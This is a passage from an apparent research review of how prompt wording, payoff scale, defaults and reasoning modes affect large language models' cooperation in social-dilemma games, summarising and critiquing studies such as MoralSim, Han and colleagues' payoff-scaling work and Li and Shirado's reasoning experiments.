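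GPT-4o cooperated in 72% of stories about allies and 44% of stories about enemies, while Llama cooperated in 54% and 40%. All three models cooperated at least 70% of the time in stories about global politics in the present century, but Llama cooperated in only 26% of stories about sporting events. These factors also combined in odd ways. Setting stories in an imaginary world instead of the real one did not change GPT-4o's average cooperation rate, but it lowered the rate from 98% to 37% in stories about allies in the fifth century.

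The models never saw the payoffs, so these figures do not compare different descriptions of the same game. Robinson and Burden told the story-writing model to leave the numbers out, so each decision depended on outcomes such as frustration, a better reputation or a strained partnership. In their sample story, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank choose between strict and flexible loans. If only the IMF chooses strict terms, it feels "frustrated and concerned". If both choose flexible terms, they face serious difficulties and a strained partnership.

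In a prisoner's dilemma, the IMF must do worse when it chooses strict terms and the World Bank is flexible than when both are flexible. A reader could easily think the opposite, and cooperating by choosing strict terms would then be a sensible selfish choice even if the IMF expected the World Bank to be flexible. Stories about allies and stories about enemies may imply different payoffs as well as describing different relationships.

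Robinson and Burden made one change that left each story intact, presenting it once with the cooperative choice as option A and once with it as option B. Swapping the letters reversed the decision in 15% of cases for Llama and Claude and 21% for GPT-4o. Cooperation usually fell when the cooperative choice came second. For GPT-4o, it fell by more than 30 points in a few combinations of topic, world and relationship. Some of these reversals may come from random sampling, but randomness alone would not favour the first option. An experimenter who compares two wordings has to balance the order of the answers in both, as with pre-filled choices.

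### Contracts, private data and household cleaner

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoralSim, a set of games with explicit payoffs that set moral reasons against earnings. Nine models played repeated two-player games in a neutral version and in three stories. In one story, business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In another, rival AI companies can train their models on private messages. In the third, makers of a household cleaner sold as environmentally safe can secretly switch to a harmful formula. The model's partner followed a script, either always cooperating or always defecting, so the two players could not keep reacting to each other's moves as two agents might.

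In the cleaner story's prisoner's dilemma, two companies compete for 88 customers. If both use the safe formula, each gets 44. If only one switches, it gets 66 and the other gets 22. If both switch, a scandal leaves each with 30.

Across all games, the moral stories raised cooperation in every model, by 24.5 points on average. But the results that Backmann and colleagues report for each configuration of the prisoner's dilemma average out to a rise of only 9 points.

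| Model | All games, neutral / moral | Prisoner's dilemma, neutral / moral |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% / 76% | 34% / 57% |
| GPT-4o | 20% / 68% | 8% / 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% / 56% | 21% / 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% / 49% | 16% / 24% |
| o3-mini | 20% / 47% | 33% / 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% / 30% | 2% / 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% / 23% | 9% / 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% / 15% | 1% / 1% |
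| Qwen3 235B | 0% / 8% | 0% / 1% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the moral stories had a large effect on the two GPT-4o models and Claude but little effect on most others. The drop for o3-mini may be due to chance, because Backmann and colleagues ran each configuration only five times and that model tended to cooperate throughout a run or not at all.

The rest of the average rise comes from the other game, which Backmann and colleagues call a public goods game. The rise there was about 40 points, but in all three moral stories the pool pays back only what the players put in. If one company contributes 93 and the other nothing, each receives 46.5, so the contributor has given half its money to a rival. In their general description of public goods games, they call this case degenerate because neither the player nor the group gains from a contribution. Contributing in these stories shows honesty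 or generosity, but it does not solve a social dilemma.

The contract story shows how much the form of the question can matter. In the game where the models named an amount, all nine reported at least 98% of their earnings when the partner reported truthfully and nobody risked bankruptcy. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the same contract and an equally honest partner, they had to choose between reporting their true earnings and reporting zero. Gemini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reported zero every time. The payoffs also differ between the two games, so the format may not be the only reason. Backmann and colleagues suspect that listing cheating as an option in the prompt makes it look legitimate.

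Besides changing the labels, the moral stories add a promise that the agent would break by not cooperating, or customers and an environment that it would harm. An agent that cares about these things has a reason to cooperate that is missing from the neutral game, even though its earnings are the same. A larger response to such a story therefore need not mean that the agent's disposition to cooperate has changed.

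Backmann and colleagues also tested whether rewording the prompt alone changed cooperation. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 play two of the configurations with three paraphrases of the prompt each, and cooperation changed by only 1.8 points on average. But in three of the four combinations of model and configuration, the original prompt had produced cooperation of 100% or close to zero. The test therefore gives little evidence of how GPT-4o or any other model would respond to a paraphrase when its cooperation rate is closer to 50%.

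### The same game in larger and smaller numbers

Rescaling the payoffs changes a prompt's text without adding a promise or a victim. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and told each agent to minimise its total penalty. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the other player 10. Han and colleagues multiplied all four numbers by the same constant, using ten values from 0.01 to 1,000. If an agent's choices depend only on its penalties, and it weighs them in proportion to their size, it should behave the same at every scale.

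| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | 8 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | 24 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | 64 |

With samples of this size, chance alone would produce a difference of about 5 points between the highest and lowest of Claude's ten results. Han and colleagues' tests still found an effect in every model, but Claude's was small, while Grok changed from mostly defecting to nearly always cooperating. The models also moved in different directions as the numbers grew, so an average over all five would hide much of the change.

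The largest changes came at small scales, where the penalties were fractions such as 0.02 and 0.06. Such numbers may be rarer in the text that models learn from, and models also split them into tokens differently from whole numbers. Han and colleagues list this among several possible causes that their experiment cannot separate. They note that the size of the stakes usually has a modest effect on people, mostly when the sums are large relative to income, and that this differs from writing the same penalties in smaller units.

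Each agent was also told either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. Qwen3 and Grok did so at every scale, and Qwen3's overall cooperation was 80% as a selfish agent and 7% as a cooperative one. A likely explanation, which Han and colleagues raise but do not test, is that the models took "cooperative" to mean helping the police in the interrogation, not helping their partner as the experimenters intended. In this game, helping the police means betraying the partner, which is scored as defection.

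Han and colleagues also ran everything in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Within each model, the effect of scale varied by a factor of about two between languages. In English, Grok's cooperation varied by 86 points. But the Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties and then asked the agent to maximise its reward, an error they kept from the published templates they used. Differences between the results for those prompts and the English ones may come from the contradictory goal instead of the language.

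### Saving 200 or losing 400

Researchers can study gain-loss framing without a second player. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave models versions of a classic problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An outbreak threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. The loss version describes the same certain outcome as 400 deaths. People tend to take the certain option when they read about lives saved and to gamble when they read about deaths.

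Chandramouli and Gernand used four such scenarios, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, storm damage and a wildfire, each in both wordings. All six models chose the safe option more often under the gain wording. In some runs, a model could open a limited number of cards with more information about the two options before choosing. The table shows the share of safe choices under the gain wording minus the share under the loss wording, in percentage points.

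| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |

In most models, the difference between the two wordings was smaller when the prompt gave more information, but the information may not have made the models less sensitive to wording. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, such as side effects or a bad worst case. The models already chose the safe option at least 83% of the time under the gain wording, so the cards could raise safe choices mainly under the loss wording. That would shrink the difference even if the models were just as sensitive to wording as before. The runs with cards also had an extra step in the prompt, which may account for part of the drop between no cards and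 two cards.

As in Wang and Zhang's vote, some of the effect may come from what the text leaves out. "200 people are saved" does not state what happens to the other 400, while "400 people will die" does. With cards available, nearly all of the remaining difference for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak topic. Without it, the difference was at most 1 point for GPT-4.1 and 3 points for GPT-4o. The models may also have recognised the outbreak as a textbook problem. With no cards, the size of the difference varied between three wordings of the same scenarios by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

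These are choices about risk in which nobody else's decision affects the outcome, so the differences are not direct evidence about cooperation. They are relevant to loss aversion as an explanation of the give-take gap, because they show that describing an outcome as a loss can change a model's choice. They don't show whether a model would also treat giving away a token as a loss.

In the experiment, 198 students at Pennsylvania State University also saw the same scenarios and cards as the models. When they opened at most one card, the students chose the safe option 69% of the time under the gain wording and 49% under the loss wording. This 20-point gap seems smaller than any of the models' gaps without cards, but Chandramouli and Gernand rightly decline to compare the sizes. The students always read about the outbreak and the fund as gains, and then about the storm and the wildfire as losses,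 so topic, order and wording all changed together. They also decided how many cards to open. A fair comparison would show people each topic in either wording, in random order, and fix the number of cards in advance.

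## Whether a model's cooperation is stable across wordings and games

Wording can change how much a model cooperates without erasing the differences between models. If every model gives less when the instructions mention rivals, the most generous model may still give the most. So if models have stable dispositions, their ranking by cooperation should stay roughly the same when researchers paraphrase a game, and preferences estimated from a model's choices in one game should predict its choices in another.

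### Dividing up the variation

Researchers can test whether models keep the same order of cooperation across wordings by dividing the variation in cooperation into parts due to the model, the wording and the combination of the two. The table shows cooperation rates from two invented experiments, each with three models and two wordings.

| Invented model | First experiment, wording 1 | First experiment, wording 2 | Second experiment, wording 1 | Second experiment, wording 2 |
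|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 40% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 10% | 80% | 0% |
| Average | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

Average cooperation falls by 20 points in both experiments. In the first, A cooperates most and C least under either wording, but in the second the order reverses.

Cooperation averages 50% overall. In the first experiment, model C averages 30%, 20 points below that, and wording 2 averages 40%, 10 points below. If these two effects simply added up, C would cooperate 20% of the time under wording 2. It cooperates 10% of the time, so the remaining 10 points come from the combination of that model with that wording. Squaring each effect and summing over all six cells gives 1,600 for the model, 600 for the wording and 400 for the combination, or 62%, 23% and 15% of the variation. In the second experiment, the shares are 9%, 13% and 78%.

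Wording can account for a large share of the variation in cooperation even when differences between models are stable. A large share for the combination of model and wording is a bigger problem, because a model's result under one wording is then a poor guide to how it will compare with other models under another. The shares also depend on which models and wordings the researchers include. Adding a model that always free rides would raise the share due to the model without making the other models more consistent across wordings.

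Han and colleagues did a similar analysis of their prisoner's dilemma results, but looked at the scale of the payoffs instead of the wording. Most of the variation came from differences between models and from differences in how they responded to scale. Gemini's lowest cooperation rate at any scale was higher than the highest rate for Claude or Qwen3. But Grok was the least cooperative of the five models at one scale and the most cooperative at another. They conclude that researchers should not treat cooperation rates as fixed traits of a model. The order also changed in Wang and Zhang's imaginary vote, where DeepSeek chose option B most often of seven model families under one prompt and least often under the other.

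Smaller changes in wording have had less effect. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* compared "Now make your decision" with "Please make your decision now" and found no credible difference in how close the players came to an efficient outcome. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Llama 3.3 contributed about 94% of its tokens whether or not the prompt presented the game as a community project, and o1-mini was much less cooperative under both descriptions. But that comparison covers only two models, and their levels of cooperation were so different that even a large effect of wording could have left their order unchanged.

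### A pre-filled number in four wordings

Montero-Porras and colleagues tested how strongly seven models follow a pre-filled choice. Four came from OpenAI: GPT-5.1 and the full, Mini and Nano versions of GPT-5.4. The other three were Qwen3.5 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model made single decisions in two games, with no feedback and no information about the other players' choices.

In the extraction game, each of four players takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. If a player takes *x* and the whole group takes *X*, that player earns

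*x* × (2.3 − 0.025*X*).

Each player earns 13.2 if all four take 11, 9 if they all take 18, and nothing if they all take 23. A purely selfish player who expects the others to be equally selfish takes about 18. Montero-Porras and colleagues pre-filled a default of 0, 11, 18, 23, 26 or 30. They included 26 because it isn't the best choice by any standard of selfish or cooperative play, so a model that picks it is probably just following the default.

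In the threshold game, each of four players starts with 50 units and can contribute up to 30. If the group contributes at least 60 in total, the players keep what is left in their private accounts. Otherwise, they lose 90% of it. The pre-filled contribution was 0, 15 (an equal share of the threshold) or 30.

Each pre-filled number came with one of four sentences. A control prompt contained no default at all.

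Montero-Porras and colleagues analyzed the models' answer probabilities instead of sampled answers. Some models produce a number one digit at a time, so the probability of 26 is the probability of a 2 multiplied by the probability that a 6 follows it (for example, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72). The providers reveal only the five most likely candidates at each step, so the researchers excluded cases where the valid answers among them had a combined probability below 0.90.

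Net pull is the probability that the model gives the pre-filled number minus the probability that it gives the same number without a default. Without a default, Gemma 4 31B gave 26 with a probability close to zero. With 26 pre-filled and the neutral sentence, the probability was 0.62, so the net pull was about 0.62. The net pull was about 0.49 with the permissive sentence and about 1 when the system "suggested" 26.

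The next table shows the average net pull over all models and pre-filled numbers.

| Sentence after the pre-filled number | Extraction game | Threshold game |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: the value is pre-selected, "you can change it if you want" | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Explicit: the value is pre-filled, "you may keep it or choose another" | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Permissive: the value appears by default, "select whatever number you prefer" | 0.42 | 0.15 |
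| Suggestion: "The system suggests" the value, "choose your preferred number" | 0.70 | 0.32 |

The permissive sentence produced the weakest pull in both games. In the extraction game, it weakened the pull of every number, including 11, which would have been best for the group. Calling the number a suggestion strengthened its pull in the extraction game but not in the threshold game.

These averages hide large differences between models. The probabilities below are for the answer 26 when it was pre-filled in the extraction game.

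| Model | Neutral | Explicit | Permissive | Suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Qwen3.5 went from never giving the pre-filled answer to nearly always giving it. GPT-5.1 almost always gave it, and Llama almost never did. But Llama's low rate was specific to that number. When the pre-filled answer was 18, its response depended entirely on the wording.

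The models' net pull also depended on the game. With the neutral sentence, GPT-5.4 had an average net pull of 0.63 in the extraction game and 0.04 in the threshold game, while Llama's averages were 0.35 and 0.97. Averaged over the four wordings, the correlation between the seven models' pull in one game and their pull in the other was almost exactly zero. As Montero-Porras and colleagues caution, the games differ in more than whether players give or take, so the contrast does not show that this difference changes how models follow defaults.

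Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that susceptibility to defaults depends on both the model and the prompt, and that the wording matters more than the model. The first conclusion has better support than the second. If the variation in their published averages is divided as in the invented example, the model accounts for 38% of it in the extraction game, the wording for 33% and the combination of the two for 29%. In the threshold game, the shares are 61%, 11% and 28%. These shares are rough because some models lack results for some of the pre-filled numbers, but the wording doesn't account for more than the model in either game.

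They also found that defaults had a stronger pull toward numbers other than the model's favourite among those tested. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because a number that already has a probability of 0.7 can gain at most 0.3. The word "favourite" can also mislead. GPT-5.4's net pull toward its favourite, 30, was 0.95, so without a default it must have given that answer a probability of no more than 0.05. The pull was weaker when the prompt allowed only 0, 15 and 30 as answers.

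Net pull does not measure cooperation. A model that follows every default will take 11 or 26 tokens depending on which number the interface shows, so whoever sets the default determines how much the model cooperates. A model that ignores defaults could be consistently cooperative or consistently selfish.

### How people respond to defaults

The extraction game comes from *From self-interest to collective action* (Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 412 people played it for ten rounds in fixed groups of four. During the first five rounds, some groups saw a default of 11 already filled in, some saw 23 and the rest saw no default.

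In the first round, people took an average of 14.4 tokens without a default, 12.9 with a cooperative default of 11 and 19.8 with a selfish default of 23. They moved 44% of the way to the cooperative default and 63% of the way to the selfish one. The seven language models moved an average of 110% and 59% of the way, so they overshot the cooperative default and responded to the selfish one about as much as people did.

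The cooperative default made a significant difference to people's cooperation for about three rounds and the selfish one for all five, but once the defaults disappeared, the three conditions no longer differed significantly. In an earlier public goods experiment, however, Fosgaard and Piovesan found that people who had seen a free-riding default cooperated less in a later game without defaults than people who had seen a cooperative default. The language models made only one decision each, so nobody knows how long a default would affect them.

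Before the extraction game, the participants had divided money with a stranger in a separate task that measured their concern for others. The selfish default mainly raised extraction among people with high concern for others, and the cooperative default mainly lowered it among people with low concern. This fits the idea that people start from different inclinations and the default pulls them away from their usual choice. But the experiment presented the number in only one way, so it can't show whether people would respond as strongly as the models did to a change in the accompanying sentence.

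Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, compared fourteen models with people in a task that involved no other players. Participants could pay to uncover the values of prizes before choosing one of several baskets. People chose the default basket 88% of the time, compared with 51% for the same basket when no default was set. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and two other models always chose the default. The default was usually a sensible choice, so following it raised earnings. But many models also followed random suggestions far more often than people did. When a suggestion came after the first choice, people accepted it 25% of the time, and many of the models accepted it between 42% and 77% of the time.

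Stronger reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, followed the default and the suggestions about as often as people did. When Cherep and colleagues set GPT-5's reasoning effort to the minimum, it accepted the default 99% of the time, but at medium effort, it accepted the default less often than people did. Montero-Porras and colleagues tested their models with reasoning switched off, so their results may overstate how much wording affects those models in ordinary use.

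### Predicting choices in a new game

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* provides the strongest evidence that preferences carry over between games. The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three two-player games: a public goods game, a common-pool game and a collective-risk dilemma, in which the players may lose part of their money unless they contribute enough together. Each game lasted one to five rounds, and the prompt stated the rule the other player would follow. Choices could also help or harm an environmental outcome that earned nobody money.

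The researchers assumed that a model values an outcome at

*m* × [(1 − *a*) × own earnings + *a* × partner's earnings] − *q* × (gap in earnings) + *v* × (environmental outcome).

Here *a* measures altruism, and *m*, *q* and *v* are the weights on money, equality and the environment. A negative *q* means the model's choices favor inequality. The absolute values of the three weights sum to one.

In the researchers' formula, a model is more likely to choose options it values more, but it can still choose a lower-valued one. A number called precision controls how strongly the difference in value affects the probabilities. Suppose a selfish agent has two options and values free riding 0.1 more than cooperating. It cooperates 12% of the time with a precision of 20 and 38% of the time with a precision of 5. Someone who ignored errors could mistake that 38% for altruism. The formula also allows for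 short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last choice and occasional random answers.

The researchers estimated all of these numbers from choices in one game and used them to predict choices in another. They compared the predictions with those of a benchmark agent that acts almost perfectly on the preferences its instructions describe. The transferred estimates generally predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as this benchmark. They were more accurate in every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma. They were slightly less accurate when predicting Qwen's choices in the common pool and when predicting Muse's choices in the public goods game from its choices in the common pool.

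This supports the idea that a model's choices follow something more general than the rules of one game. But the transfer results average over 23 personas, each told, for example, to care only about its own earnings or to give its partner's earnings equal weight. The model received the same instructions in each game, so at least part of the consistency must come from them. Even with the same instructions, the estimates could differ a lot between games. A persona told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.42 in the common pool.

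Without a persona, the estimates of altruism were close to zero for all three models in all three games, which is consistent but points to selfishness rather than cooperation. In 15 separate tasks of the kind researchers use to measure people's preferences, however, all three models gave roughly equal weight to their own and the other person's earnings. Estimates from these tasks predicted lower earnings for the models than they obtained in the games, including in final rounds, where planning ahead could not matter. A questionnaire or a simple division of money may therefore be a poor predictor of how a model will behave in a social dilemma.

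The researchers used only one description of each game and one wording for each persona. They acknowledge that they did not test how wording affects the estimates.

### Fixed reasoning and copied behaviour

Teo looks for stability in how far ahead a model reasons. In level-k theory, a level-0 player does not think strategically, a level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, and so on. In the usual test, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, aiming for two-thirds of the average pick. If level 0 picks 50, level 1 picks 33, level 2 picks 22 and level 3 picks 15. Teo argues that a model has a fixed level for each category of game, which it reproduces from training and does not update during the game.

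He tested 360 combinations of settings with Qwen 2.5 models. People's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens per round in the public goods game he used as a benchmark, whereas the models' contributions stayed flat or rose on average. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, but it did not cut its contribution in a round the prompt identified as the last. Both findings fit a player that recognises the type of game and then sticks to one response.

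The level-k explanation fits less well. In the guessing game, larger models guessed lower only if one leaves out two of the six models, including the largest. In the public goods game, any selfish player from level 1 upwards should free ride, so differences in reasoning depth can't explain why one model contributes more than another unless the models also value something besides their own earnings.

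Teo found that cooperative and competitive wording had no significant effect on average contributions across all the models. Competitive wording raised opening contributions in smaller models but lowered them in larger ones, and these effects largely cancelled out in the average. The models responded differently to wording even though their contributions were steady from round to round.

Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, compared three small models with more than 500 people who had played games at a festival in Barcelona. In all 121 games, each player earned 10 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. The payoffs for cooperating alone and defecting alone varied, so only some of the games were prisoner's dilemmas. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced the human pattern closely. Its cooperation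 rates had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, compared with 0.78 for the standard prediction for rational, selfish players. Qwen 2.5 7B matched that prediction more closely than it matched people.

A single cooperation rate would not show whether a model's cooperation rises and falls with the payoffs as people's does. Cera Palatsi and colleagues found this pattern in Llama, but only after changing their method. When they asked for a one-letter answer, Llama's choices looked almost random. They rewrote the instructions several times, removing words such as "opponent" and stating that players were not competing. They then had Llama reason in steps, used Qwen to discard illogical answers and used Qwen again to extract the choice.

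All three models went through the final procedure and still behaved differently, so the procedure alone didn't create Llama's pattern. But it did select answers that made sense of the payoffs, and Cera Palatsi and colleagues did not test whether the pattern would hold under a new paraphrase. They have used Llama to predict cooperation in 320 more games and registered a plan to test those predictions with people.

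### People respond to wording too

One reply to the evidence of instability is that people are also sensitive to frames, yet psychologists still describe some of them as more cooperative than others. Few people would count as having a cooperative disposition if it had to hold under every description of a game. In the Zurich label experiment, people's concern for others predicted their contributions well when the game was called the "Community Game" but hardly at all when it was called the "Wall Street Game". Gächter and colleagues found that changing the game from giving to taking turned some conditional cooperators into free riders.

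This reply rebuts the claim that a single framing effect, however large, shows that a model has no disposition, but it doesn't show that the model has one. Psychologists credit people with dispositions because of other evidence. When Gächter and colleagues retested students after four months, about six in ten fell into the same category as before, well above chance. In the extraction game, people's earlier choices about dividing money helped predict how they responded to a default. Most of the festival players in Barcelona fit recognisable types, such as the 17% who cooperated in nearly every game.

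The evidence for language models is mixed. Choices in one game help to predict choices in another, but mostly for models told what to value. Choices in simple division tasks help to predict people's behaviour, but they predicted the models' behaviour poorly.

Persona instructions moved the average estimate of altruism from 0.05 to 0.93 in the games. This doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks a stable disposition, since a person asked to play a selfish character might do so without becoming selfish. But a sentence that only presents a pre-filled number gives the model no new goal. Such a sentence moved the probability of an answer from 0 to 0.90 for Qwen3.5, so the model's answer under either wording is weak evidence of what it would do under another.

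To compare people and models more fairly, researchers could give the same people and models several paraphrases of one game, then a second game with different payoffs. They could estimate each participant's preferences from the first game under one wording and use them to predict that participant's choices in the second game under another. If the predictions were equally accurate for people and models, researchers would have as much reason to attribute a disposition to the models as to the people.

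## How reasoning and newer models change the level of cooperation

A model that always or never cooperates shows no give-take gap. The gap may be missing only because the model's cooperation rate is already at its maximum or minimum, which researchers call a ceiling or floor effect. Many newer models nearly always defect in a one-shot dilemma, so a framing test may detect no effect even if wording affects how they weigh the options.

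### Floors and ceilings

Suppose that moving from the take-some frame to the give-some frame triples the odds that a model cooperates.

| Cooperation when taking | Odds | Odds after tripling | Cooperation when giving | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 3 to 99 | 3% | +2 points |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 3 to 4 | 43% | +23 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | +25 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 297 to 1 | 99.7% | +1 |

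The frame has the same effect on the odds in every row. But in the top row, the expected result of 100 runs per frame is one cooperative answer under one frame and three under the other, a difference that chance could easily produce.

In Lorè and Heydari's experiment, the effect of the framing story on GPT-4's cooperation depended on the game. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) compares a story about a business meeting with one about friends, using cooperation rates read off the published charts. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated 0% of the time in the business story and 98.7% in the story about friends. In a game where cooperating is also the best selfish choice, it cooperated every time in both stories, so that game alone would not have revealed the effect.

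When a model already cooperates nearly all the time, its response to other changes can be hard to detect too. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Qwen cooperated in every round under both arrangements.

When a model nearly always chooses the same option, a small change to the prompt can reveal a framing effect. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B on a risky choice described as a gain or as a loss. The model nearly always took the safe option under both descriptions. When the prompt also named the experiment, it took the safe option 99.4% of the time under the gain wording and 37.5% under the loss wording. The model may have been reproducing a textbook result, but its answers were clearly not fixed, despite the original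 null result.

### Reasoning in a public goods game

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tests whether reasoning lowers cooperation. In its public goods game, each of four players has 100 points and contributes all or nothing. The game doubles the pool and divides it equally among the four, so a player who contributes gives up 100 points and gets 50 back from that contribution.

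GPT-4o contributed in 96% of 100 trials when it answered directly. Li and Shirado then used chain-of-thought prompting, which makes a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Five or six steps cut cooperation by roughly 60%, and the rate was 33% with 15 steps. In another condition, the model saw its first answer and could revise it, which lowered cooperation to about 40%. In one five-step trial, GPT-4o included maximising self-interest in its last step.

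Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. They tested five model families, with 100 trials per game.

| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Share given in dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% | 50% / 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% | 47% / 30% |
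| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% | 49% / 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% | 41% / 32% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off / on | 100% / 0% | 64% / 0% | 50% / 10% |

Cooperation fell in every comparison, but by very different amounts. Switching on thinking took Qwen3 from full cooperation to none in the prisoner's dilemma and lowered Claude's rate by only 4 points. DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected without any reasoning mode, so reasoning alone does not determine how much a model cooperates. In the first three families, the two models may also differ in other parts of their training.

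The order of the answers may account for part of the fall in cooperation. Cooperating was always option A, and Robinson and Burden found that models usually cooperate less when the cooperative option comes second. If reasoning weakens a preference for the first option, cooperation will fall even when the model is no more selfish. But the reasoning versions also gave less in the dictator game, which had no lettered options, so order cannot explain the whole fall.

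Fifteen of the twenty rates for the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game are within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. This leaves little room to detect a framing effect in most of the models by rewording these games.

The other three games measured whether models would pay to punish unfair or uncooperative players. The reasoning versions of the GPT, Gemini and Qwen models punished less than the non-reasoning versions in all three. The reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished less in one game and more in the other two, so reasoning affected punishment less consistently than it affected cooperation.

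Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four. Groups of GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, and groups of o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 cooperated somewhat more over time and GPT-4o less. So o1 may still respond to what others do, even though its cooperation rate in a single decision is low.

### The game retold as a community project

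David Guzman Piedrahita and co-authors reached a similar conclusion about reasoning in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, using a repeated game with optional punishment. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. Each round, every agent joins a group with or without sanctions and contributes up to 20 tokens to that group's pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it among the group's members. In the group with sanctions, agents can then pay to reward or punish one another.

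The four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. But o3-mini, one of the reasoning models, contributed more at higher reasoning effort, averaging 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high setting had only one run, and nearly 30% of its contributions were 5 tokens or fewer, which the researchers defined as free riding. Still, these figures are not evidence that more reasoning always makes a model less cooperative.

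To test robustness, the researchers retold the game as a "community project initiative" in which "community members" make "investments". They kept the payoffs the same and tested one model of each kind.

| | Original wording | Community project |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, share of tokens contributed | 93.5% | 94.0% |
| o1-mini, share of contributions that were free riding | 69.3% | 45.7% |
| o1-mini, share of choices to join the group with sanctions | 28.0% | 28.6% |

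Guzman Piedrahita and co-authors conclude that the story did not significantly alter the models' core behaviour. This is fair if it means that Llama remained far more cooperative than o1-mini, but it is not good evidence that wording had no effect. Llama already contributed 93.5% of the maximum, so it had little room to respond to a friendlier story. Free riding fell by 24 percentage points in o1-mini, which had more room to change, and this was not because more agents chose the group with sanctions.

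The researchers report no statistical test of the difference. They ran the community version once and compared it with an average of five runs. One run contains 105 contributions, but the agents reacted to one another's earlier choices, so the run is much closer to one observation than to 105.

In other single runs, which changed the payoffs or the number of tokens, o1-mini's free riding ranged from 51.4% to 90.5%. Much of this spread may be chance, because free riding was highest in the run with the largest return on contributions, where one would expect more cooperation. The community version still had less free riding than any of these runs. That result could reflect a large framing effect or an unusual run, and several more runs of each version would help to show which.

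The new text also changed more than the labels. When agents chose a group, it included an instruction to think about the best approach for themselves "and potentially for the community's overall success". The original prompts had no such hint, so even a reliable fall in free riding could come from the hint instead of the story.

### Newer models in one-shot games

By 2026, low cooperation was no longer limited to reasoning models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and a traveller's dilemma, in which two players gain by undercutting each other's price. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always defected when a game was played only once, and Gemini did so with and without reasoning. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it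 free-rode in about 80% of cases.

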